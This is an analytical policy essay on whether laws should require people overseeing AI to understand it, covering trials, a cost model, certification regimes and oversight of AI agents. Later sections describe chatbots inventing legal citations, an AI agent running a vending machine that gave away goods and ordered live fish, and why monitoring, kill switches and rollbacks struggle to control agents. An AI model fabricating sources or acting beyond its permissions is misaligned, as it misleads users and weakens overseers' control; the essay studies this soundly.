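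A minimum-understanding rule might change the pattern, though, if it taught people when to trust the software. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical experiment gave people no practice and never told them which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that gave such feedback. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the uncertainty was wide enough to include no benefit. When people received explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31.

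None of these experiments varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them may explain the result. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this. If feedback does help, legislators could reduce the losses from wrong overrides by requiring officers to practise on old files and see the true outcomes, instead of attending a lecture. This training would suit benefits work better than recruitment, because a benefits investigation eventually shows which claimants were honest.

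### Physicians with AI and AI alone

Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than they gave. The researchers did not test why these physicians scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

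Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring scheme as the earlier trial, but their system set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticised both analyses. Physicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. They attribute the improvement since the earlier trial to tailoring the model for collaboration, not to a better model. Neither trial tested training, and comparing results across trials is less reliable than randomising within one. Still, the results are a reason to consider redesigning the software before requiring an exam, if the aim is for doctors to make better use of good advice.

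The physicians in the second trial came close to the AI's score but did not beat it. If that held in real clinics, a law requiring a qualified doctor to review every diagnosis would take up doctors' time without making the diagnoses more accurate. Its supporters would need another justification, such as that a patient should have someone who answers for the decision. However, written cases leave out examining and talking to the patient, and physicians who consulted the AI after answering did worse than before on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

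According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians with language models do better on average than clinicians without them, but results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was substantial. The medical reference service epocrates reports that Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors, writing in JAMA in August 2026, think AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI at five basic cognitive tasks. This forecast suggests that a law requiring human review of such tasks should have an expiry date, or at least a date by which legislators must review the evidence again.

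### The Swedish mammography trial

Most research on people working with AI measures task performance soon after the AI gives advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that few measured what happened to patients. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, measured this in a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them detect cancers.

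Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but chance could explain the difference. Sánchez adds that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

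The trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so these results are for radiologists working with AI. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* offers a rough comparison of AI alone with radiologists, using 249,402 past screenings in Denmark. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' rate of false alarms, the AI caught 1,273 of 2,033 cancers, and the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught 1,291. The AI and the radiologists each found some cancers that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

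The Swedish result mainly shows how a legal minimum could do harm by delaying the use of AI. The radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year had to wait a year while its staff took a course to qualify to use the software, radiologists would miss about 140 cancers at screening that they could have found with AI. Some of those women would find a lump later and still recover, and some of the cancers might never have caused harm. But the delay would be hard to justify unless the course prevented a comparable number of mistakes. The trial provides no evidence that it would, but it also doesn't show that a course is useless, because it didn't randomise how much the radiologists knew about AI.

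### A break-even condition

A minimum is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than everything it costs. For each decision, that means:

*e* × *g* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *o* × *K* + *C* + *B*

Here *e* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *g* is the increase in the share of those errors that people catch, and *H* is the harm from an uncaught error. *o* is the increase in the share of correct outputs that people override, and *K* is the harm from overriding one. *C* is the cost of compliance, including training and extra time, and *B* is the value of the benefits lost because organisations use less AI or start using it later.

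Suppose, using invented figures, that an uncaught error and a wrong override each do harm worth 10,000. The rule raises the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points, say from 50% to 70%, but also leads people to override an extra 1% of correct outputs. Compliance costs 3 per decision, and no organisation gives up or delays a useful system.

| Per decision | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
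|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by catching more errors | 100 | 20 |
| Harm from overriding more correct outputs | 95 | 99 |
| Compliance cost | 3 | 3 |
| Net effect of the rule | +2 | −82 |

Almost all the loss comes from people overriding correct outputs, and very little from the compliance cost that legislators discuss most. An AI system that is wrong 1% of the time produces 99 correct outputs for every error, so even a slight increase in suspicion does a lot of damage. With these figures, the rule's benefits equal its losses when the AI is wrong about 4.9% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the rule would break even only if it led people to override fewer than one in about 580 of the correct outputs they would otherwise have accepted.

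The Estonian school experiment shows how badly a course can fail this test. Pupils who read the longer text on ChatGPT adopted 7.2 points fewer wrong recommendations but rejected 17.7 points more correct ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, such a text would be worth reading only if the AI was wrong more than 71% of the time. (The first of these differences may also have been due to chance.)

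The case for a minimum is much stronger for fraud scores, because the relevant error rate is the one among the outputs that people act on. The DWP's model may be right about the great majority of all requests, but most of those never reach an officer. By a rough estimate, 77 or 78 of every hundred requests it flags come from honest people. With the other invented figures unchanged, a minimum would gain about 1,525 for each flagged request. However, hiding the score from employees, as the DWP does, is cheaper and might achieve as much, so legislators should compare a minimum with that option as well as with doing nothing.

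The result also changes when the two mistakes do unequal harm. If an uncaught error is a missed cancer and a wrong override means only a second scan, *K* might be 500 instead of 10,000. The rule would then gain about 12 per decision even with an AI error rate of 1%. So organisations can make a minimum worthwhile by making wrong overrides easy to correct. For example, an officer who disagrees with a score could send the file to a colleague instead of deciding it herself.

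Lost benefits can easily cancel a small gain from the rule. Suppose that AI is worth 50 per decision to the public and that the rule discourages organisations from using it in one decision out of 20. At an error rate of 5%, the public would gain 2 on each remaining decision but lose 50 on each decision made without AI, an average loss of about 0.6 per decision.

### Rare disasters and harms without a price

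The calculation uses average harm, which a single disaster can dominate. The AI with a 1% error rate might also make a catastrophic mistake once in a million decisions, with each such mistake doing 500 million in harm. If trained people catch an extra 20% of these mistakes too, the rule prevents a further 100 of harm per decision, and a loss of 82 becomes a gain of 18. But if the catastrophe happens only once in ten million decisions, the rule still results in a loss of 72.

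Nobody could settle which of these is true by auditing a few hundred files, and an exam could not show whether trained people would recognise a mistake that most of them will never see. The 20-point gain would be measured in tests on ordinary errors. Where a disaster is possible, it may therefore be safer to limit the software, for example by capping how many payments it may stop in a day, than to count on an officer to notice a mistake. The officer's understanding would still be useful, since somebody has to know the system well enough to set the limit.

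The calculation also leaves out who suffers the harm. Sánchez describes an audit of software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software estimated how ill patients were from how much their past care had cost. Less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the software passed over many of them. When the researchers simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Legislators who care about fairness could give extra weight to errors that fall on a group the system already treats badly, though a nurse who sees one patient at a time would rarely notice such errors.

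Some people will object to assigning a value to how a claimant is treated. If she is entitled to a decision from someone who understands the grounds for it, the agency cannot refuse her one because it costs too much, just as a court cannot skip a hearing to save time. Legislators who accept this can make the entitlement a requirement and use the calculation to find the way to meet it with the least harm and expense. They should still know how much harm and expense they would be accepting. With the invented figures and an AI error rate of 1%, the total would be 82 per decision, and most of it would fall on other claimants whose correct decisions an officer had overturned.

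### Skill loss

People who rely on AI may lose the skill they need when it fails or is switched off, and a minimum might reduce that loss. The best-known evidence of the loss is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths 6 percentage points less often after their centres introduced it. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, because the study compared only 795 colonoscopies before the change with 648 after it.

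The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI. The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out other changes over those months, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The doctors found about as many advanced growths as before, so the study does not show that they missed the most dangerous ones. According to a Scimex media release, the results may not apply to less experienced doctors.

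Other research has not confirmed the fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The trial appears to be the one reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which used data from Norway's national endoscopy registry.

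Even if the fall is real, a hospital might do better to keep the software. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors' unaided detection rate falls by 6 points and AI adds 8.1 points to that lower rate, detection rises by about 2 points for patients examined with AI and falls by 6 for those examined without it. The hospital would then find more growths overall only if it used AI in more than about 74% of colonoscopies, so occasional use would leave it worse off than never using AI.

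Skill loss also affects the break-even condition over time. If officers gradually forget how to judge a file unaided, they will catch fewer errors, and any course they took will bring less benefit. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that the danger is greatest when software takes the routine cases, because people are left with only the hardest ones and lose the practice that prepared them. They do not measure this effect.

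A lecture on how AI works would not prevent any of this. Regular work without AI seems more promising, but it may not be enough. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still doing such work. Their centres had joined a trial in which the software was on for some days and off for others, and nearly half of the colonoscopies that the researchers counted after its introduction were done without AI. A minimum meant to preserve skill would therefore have to test people without the software from time to time, and give those whose skills had slipped a chance to retrain.

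## Whether a minimum can be tested and enforced

Legislators who wanted to test officers, with or without the software, could draw on existing rules about what pilots, drone users, investors and lawyers must understand.

| Regime | What it tests | Who certifies | If the person falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type rating | Knowledge of one type of aircraft, and flying it through emergencies | An examiner approved by the aviation authority | She may not fly that type |
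| EU drone test | 40 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 75% | The national aviation authority or a body it designates | She may not fly drones of 250 grams or more |
| EU appropriateness test for complex investments | Knowledge and experience of that type of product | The firm selling it | The firm must warn her, but she may still buy |
| UK appropriateness test for cryptoassets | Understanding of the product and its risks | The firm selling it | The firm may not take her order, but she may try again |
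| American lawyers' duty of technological competence | Nothing in advance | Nobody in advance; courts and disciplinary bodies judge afterwards | Fines or professional discipline |

### Type ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots seeking a type rating study the aircraft's systems and then fly it for an examiner, usually in a simulator that can reproduce engine failures and other emergencies. The test therefore covers what they know about a particular aircraft and whether they can use that knowledge when something goes wrong. Airline accidents have become rare, and these tests have probably helped. But aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

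According to the *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, one type rating covers every Boeing 737 from the first model to the 737 MAX. A pilot who already flies one version needs training only in the differences, which the FAA grades from A to E. At level A she reads a handout, and at level B she attends a lecture or takes a computer course. Levels C and D use devices that reproduce particular systems or manoeuvres. Level E requires an advanced simulator or the aircraft itself.

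A regulator could grade changes to AI systems in the same way, which would partly answer the objection that providers retrain their models too often for any certificate to stay valid. Officers might read a note when the screen layout changed, but work through a new set of past cases when the model began to make different errors. But someone has to judge how large each change is, and the provider has an interest in calling it small.

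Boeing proposed the table of differences between the MAX and its predecessor, and the FAA's pilot board validated it. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of 2020 found that avoiding simulator training was a design objective for the MAX. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two versions interchangeably.

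The MAX had new software, MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In 2013 a Boeing employee warned colleagues that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. The FAA later let Boeing remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, as AirInsight recounts. Pilots moving from the older version took a roughly two-hour computer course, with no simulator session. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

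The captain of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash, in October 2018, had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. His rating and experience did not help him with a system Boeing had left out of his training. A benefits officer could likewise pass an exam on her agency's software and still be unprepared for a weakness the provider had left out of the instructions for use.

Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS in November 2018, but this did not prevent a second crash the following March. MCAS still relied on one sensor at a time, and reading about a fault is very different from handling it while several alarms are sounding. In April 2019 the FAA's board still thought pilots needed no extra simulator training, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. By October 2020 the FAA was proposing five simulator scenarios for every MAX pilot, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training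 Requirements* (2020). Boeing also rewrote the software, so we cannot tell from the aircraft's later record how much the extra training achieved.

An examiner for AI systems would therefore need access to each new version and have to look for errors the provider had not reported.

### Online tests for drone pilots and investors

Since the end of 2020, people in the EU have had to take an online course and pass a theory test before flying all but the lightest drones, even in the lowest-risk category. The test is cheap and covers things that beginners may not know, such as where they may not fly. It is weak evidence of skill, and many candidates take it unsupervised at home. If each question has four options, someone who knows 26 of the 40 answers and guesses the rest has about a 48% chance of reaching the pass mark of 30. With a second attempt, the chance rises to about 73%.

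The EU requires more of drone pilots when a mistake could do more harm. Those who want to fly heavier drones near people must also complete practical training and pass a second theory exam. No well-known study separates the effect of these tests on accidents from the effect of height limits and other rules. A similar test could show that a caseworker knows her system's error rate and how to override a score, but not that she would notice a wrong score.

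Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that sells a complex product without giving advice must ask whether the customer has enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. The firm assesses the answers itself, and it earns money only if the customer goes ahead.

EU firms have had to assess appropriateness since 2007, but customers still lost heavily on contracts for difference, which let people bet on price movements with mostly borrowed money. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money on these contracts. It restricted how much customers could borrow and limited their losses to the money in their accounts. The losses don't prove that customers misunderstood the product, since some people knowingly gamble, but the regulator evidently did not expect better tests to solve the problem.

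Britain was stricter when it extended such tests to cryptoassets in 2023. A customer who fails twice must wait at least 24 hours before trying again, and the seller is supposed to change the questions. These rules make it harder to pass by trial and error, but the seller still writes and marks the test.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that lawyers' existing duty of competence applies to generative AI. A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what her tool can and cannot do, but need not be an expert. How much of its output she must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is not binding. State courts and disciplinary bodies enforce their own rules, usually after something has gone wrong.

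The most visible failures are briefs that cite cases invented by a chatbot. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing one, and the story received worldwide attention. Other lawyers still made the same mistake, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three of them from a case. Their firm had already warned its lawyers about the risk. The judge said there would not be so many such cases if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions on invented material, and courts were still imposing sanctions in 2026.

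These cases do not show that the duty has no effect. Many involve people representing themselves, who owe no professional duty of competence. Lawyers also file an enormous number of documents, and far more lawyers use AI than in 2023. But a lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, without understanding language models. Courts could probably prevent more of these errors by running every citation through a legal database than by testing lawyers on AI. Understanding the tool is more useful for catching subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument.

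### Disclosure and tested comprehension

Warnings and instructions help only if people read and understand them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws that require disclosure routinely fail to improve people's decisions. People don't read most disclosures, often can't understand the ones they do read, and would rather not make many of the decisions the disclosures are meant to improve. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they cost the government little and few people oppose them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect simpler forms to solve this, because the subjects are complicated and people get too many forms to pay much attention to each.

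Their argument applies well to a chatbot user who sees the same warning under every answer, but less well to a benefits officer. Most people choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives, while the officer uses the same scoring system thousands of times, her employer pays her to learn about it, and an examiner can check whether she has. Their work does give good reason to doubt that a provider's written instructions will achieve much if nobody tests the people who receive them.

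Lauren Willis, an American law professor, shares much of this pessimism about disclosure but thinks the law can require understanding in another way. In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), she proposes requiring firms to prove that their customers understand what they are buying. A regulator would set the standard, such as the share of customers who must know a product's main costs and risks. Independent testers would question a sample of actual customers. The firm could meet the standard by explaining the product better, simplifying it, or no longer selling it to people who misunderstand it.

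Willis wants firms to gain less from their customers' confusion. Since 2010, American banks have needed customers' consent before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit-card purchases. In earlier work, she described how banks used their marketing skills to persuade people to agree, including many who were likely to pay the most in fees. A bank that had to prove its customers understood the fee would have a reason to use the same skills to explain it.

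A regulator applying her method to a benefits agency would test officers instead of customers. A tester could choose 100 officers at random, without notice, and give each a few questions about the system and a set of old files containing wrong scores. Suppose the law requires at least 80% of officers to meet the standard, and the agency fails if fewer than 73 of the 100 do. An agency that just satisfies the requirement would fail about 3 tests in 100 through bad luck. An agency where only 65% of officers meet the standard would fail about 94 in 100.

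The agency would be responsible for a failure, and could respond by training its officers, redesigning the screen or hiding the scores. Testing a sample costs less than certifying everybody, and the agency cannot coach only the officers who will be tested if it does not know who they are. But a fifth of its officers could legally fall below the standard. A letting agency with three employees is too small to sample. The regulator could instead test people across many small firms that use the same software, and make the software's provider responsible for the result.

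Willis designed the method for consumers, so it could also cover people who have no employer to train them. A chatbot's provider might have to show that most users in a sample could tell from its answer about chest pain whether they needed urgent care. The provider would have to make its answers clear enough for people like the woman who asks about her own chest pain, and she would not have to pass an exam.

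### How organisations could game a rule

An agency can prepare its officers for an exam without making them better at their work. Suppose every fraudulent file in the practical exam contains a forged payslip. A training company will soon teach officers to look for forged payslips, and they will pass while still missing undeclared partners and false addresses. Examiners could make it harder to pass this way by regularly adding new kinds of errors from the agency's own investigations.

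Certificates and procedures are easy to inspect even when they show very little. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying compliance, which are either controls (checks of documents, procedures and safeguards) or empirical tests. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps a log. The list is not official or exhaustive, but an inspector who followed it would learn very little about what officers can do, because an agency could pass all seven oversight checks even if its officers had never caught an error.

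An organisation can comply on paper by employing well-qualified reviewers who then rubber-stamp the software's decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said its process sped up payment for routine procedures. The doctors were medically qualified, so a rule that only set a minimum qualification would not have changed how they worked.

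An organisation may also escape a rule by relabelling its system. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. The label is often accurate, because a person makes the decision. But "automated decision-making" is a loose term even in official statistics. The ICO reports that firms class 55% of AI applications in British finance as involving automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses as fully autonomous.

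Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when people use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look safe. They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. A regulator could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of files and comparing officers' decisions with those in similar files where they saw it. If officers refuse 60% of high-scoring claims when they see the score and 25% when they don't, the score is changing many decisions, and the rule should apply however the agency describes the system.

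### Measures that are harder to fake

Errors planted in everyday work show more about an officer than a yearly exam does. Airports already test security screeners this way. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. A benefits agency could add invented claims that have wrong scores to officers' ordinary files, as long as it made sure no real claimant lost money.

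Planted errors may, however, be easier to find than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that they can overstate how well reviewers detect errors. People also tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. If an officer decides 2,000 files a year and the system is wrong in 1% of them, she sees about 20 real errors. Adding 24 planted errors more than doubles the total, and she will probably pay more attention. Her extra attention helps claimants while it lasts, but the measured catch rate will not show how well she would perform without the planted files.

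Override rates are very easy to collect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, proposes comparing override rates with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a system that is sometimes wrong is not reviewing its output. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and an officer overrides it in 4%, she must have accepted at least 6 wrong outputs in every 100. But an override rate of 10% does not show that she is reviewing well. An officer who overrode one output in ten at random would match the error rate while catching only a tenth of the errors. If an agency rewarded officers for reaching a target rate, some would override outputs more or less at random to reach it.

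Review times are most useful when they are impossibly short, since nobody can assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Longer times prove less, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and an experienced one may need only a minute for a simple claim. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have. If a competent officer needs nine minutes and the agency allows four, the inspector should look first at the caseload.

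Recording what a reviewer opens may be more informative. In an experiment on AI-drafted briefs in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. Benefits work is harder, because an officer can open the right payslip and still misjudge it. She could also learn to open every document without reading any of them.

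To catch rubber-stamping, an agency could take a sample of cases in which officers agreed with the AI and have a second officer decide them without seeing the score or the first decision. This kind of audit takes skilled people's time, and the second officer may make the same mistake as the first. But an audit is harder to fake than a log, because it can reveal errors that the first officer didn't know she had made.

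Audits can also show where human review is unnecessary. *Counting the Bandages* advises organisations to skip review of a kind of task only after about 3/*q* error-free audits in a row, where *q* is the highest error rate they would accept without review. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of *n* error-free audits in a row would be (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. An agency willing to accept a 1% error rate would therefore need about 300 error-free audits. In the experiment, the AI made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which by this rule supports only the claim that its error rate was below about 2.1%.

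### Penalties for failed oversight

Penalties can make an officer check more carefully if they depend on whether her decision is right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who gains a reward γ for a correct decision, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost λ if she decides for herself. If *P*<sub>H</sub> and *P*<sub>AI</sub> are the chances that she and the AI are right, she accepts the AI's advice when:

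*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose an officer would be right 85% of the time on her own, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she counts the effort of deciding for herself as a loss of 1 point. If the reward for a right decision and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10 points, she accepts the AI's advice whenever it is right at least 75% of the time, so she follows it although her own judgement is better. If they add up to 40 points, the threshold rises to 82.5% and she decides for herself.

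The model assumes that she knows both accuracy rates and faces the same penalty for a wrong decision whether or not she followed the AI. In many offices, a mistake is easier to excuse when the employee followed the software than when she overruled it. She would defer to the AI more often if wrong overrides carried the heavier penalty.

Liability can also change whom people use AI for. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), which also uses a formal model, finds that liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients can reduce their access to AI. If a system is less accurate for one group, doctors who fear liability have a reason to stop using it for those patients. This protects patients its errors would have harmed, but others in the group lose a system that would have helped them.

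Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, examines how penalties that companies write into their own contracts could help a provider prove to a client that competent people back up its AI. The client can see that the provider has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could rescue a job when the AI fails. The provider could show its confidence by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, a promise that a competitor with no real human backup would find too expensive. The paper does not model fines by regulators, so it is not evidence that heavy fines undermine oversight.

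The amount a provider must promise depends on how often clients can prove a failure. If a contract is worth €100,000 and clients can prove 80% of failures, the provider must promise at least €125,000 to make up for the failures clients cannot prove. Bauer assumes that proof becomes harder when the checker and the system rely on the same underlying AI model, because both then miss some of the same errors. If this lowers the share of provable failures from 80% to 48%, the promise must be about €208,000. The amount must also not exceed what the provider can pay or what a court will enforce.

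American courts generally enforce agreed damages only as reasonable compensation, which Bauer caps at €100,000 in this example. Clients can never prove every failure, so no promise to pay within that cap is large enough, and the contract cannot show that the human backup is real. English courts may enforce more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that they would recognise an interest in real human backup only where such promises could work, and whether they could work depends partly on what courts will enforce.

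In the model, this circularity gives English law two stable outcomes. The higher is four times the loss, a figure Bauer bases on a case in which a court upheld a default interest rate four times the normal one, and the lower is compensation alone. If the expected multiple falls below about 1.77, it keeps falling until only compensation is left. This could happen if insurance were withdrawn for long enough, because providers could not afford to promise as much. Courts would not necessarily return to the higher multiple when insurance came back.

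A computer has checked the proofs that such outcomes exist and that the fall persists under the model's conditions, but judges may not behave as the model assumes. The figures are calibrated, not estimated from data. Bauer knows of no decision on whether human backup is a legitimate interest, and says a single ruling against it would defeat the argument for that country. Bauer, who discloses that he runs a compliance firm, also shows that the parties can limit their loss by writing a different contract. For example, a client could agree to pay part of the fee only if the provider's staff passed an audit with planted errors.

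The limits on contract penalties do not restrict fines under the AI Act or protect benefits claimants, who have no contract with the software provider. But two parts of the model also apply to public enforcement. Planted errors and random audits help a regulator prove more breaches, which reduces the fine needed to deter them. And once a fine exceeds everything a small firm owns, raising it gives the firm no more reason to train its staff.

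## Whether a minimum can work for AI agents and systems more capable than their users

In the exams and audits described so far, an officer has a file and a score, and she either approves the payment or refuses it. An AI agent may leave her with no such decision. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its scoring software with an agent that handles a suspicious claim from start to finish. It asks the claimant for documents, compares them with bank and employer records, writes the letters, and stops the payment if the claim looks false. The officer has approved only a goal and a set of permissions. She may not have time to review the agent's actions, and if it analyses bank records better than she can, she may not be able to judge its work either.

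### How much agents now do alone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

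The rate of growth is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are off by as much as individual people's times differ, the results could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. For a figure of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is longer than a working day, and few supervisors will follow that much work step by step.

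Half of attempts at 27-hour tasks fail, so someone has to identify the failures. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often do this checking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent's success at programming is therefore limited evidence about how it would handle a disputed benefits claim.

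People who aren't programmers can now use AI agents. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ordinary paying subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that detects that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

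An agent can do most of a job well and still get a bad result. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since, but the experiment shows why supervising an agent is difficult. Any one discount might have looked like good customer service, and a good record in one office did not carry over to the next.

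### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) of the AI Act, which sets out what overseers must be able to do, assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. The overseer would have to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, and it would have to be technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. But agents can work faster than anyone can read, and can hand parts of a job to other agents.

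The usual emergency tools have similar limits. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works only if a safe earlier state exists. For example, if the benefits agent has written to a claimant's employer about suspected fraud, a rollback can't undo the disclosure.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act requires little of deployers, the organisations closest to the agent's work. Deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks appear, but the Act does not clearly require them to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. The provider may itself know too little, because it has often built the agent on another company's model.

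The argument applies more strongly to following and reversing an agent's actions than to stopping the agent, because an officer can cut off its access to the payment system without understanding anything it has done. The legislators also required these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for other methods. But if Gardhouse and colleagues are even partly right, a minimum-understanding rule should not turn Article 14(4) into an exam, because it would test officers on following work that nobody can follow at the agent's speed.

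### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept much of this criticism but think human oversight can still work if most of it happens before and after the agent runs. They develop a mode of oversight that Baum and Laux identified earlier, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. She would save little time if she approved every reply, but if she only looked at monthly totals, she might discover a problem after the damage was done.

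Before the agent starts, she therefore writes what they call a normative agenda. It contains four kinds of instruction:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which comes first when they conflict
- what it may and may not do, including which data it may use and whom it may contact
- the values and commitments it should weigh when no specific rule settles the matter
- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter to her

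The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards she reads its records, looks for results she would not have wanted, and rewrites the agenda.

Reading the records matters because some errors appear only across many actions. In the example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group, who is supposed to supervise those students, might have approved each refusal separately without noticing the pattern.

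Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14(4). Readable records would let the overseer monitor the agent, and an agenda expressed as reasons would help her interpret what it did. Automatic handovers and the power to revise the agenda would let her intervene. Since Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight, writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's job.

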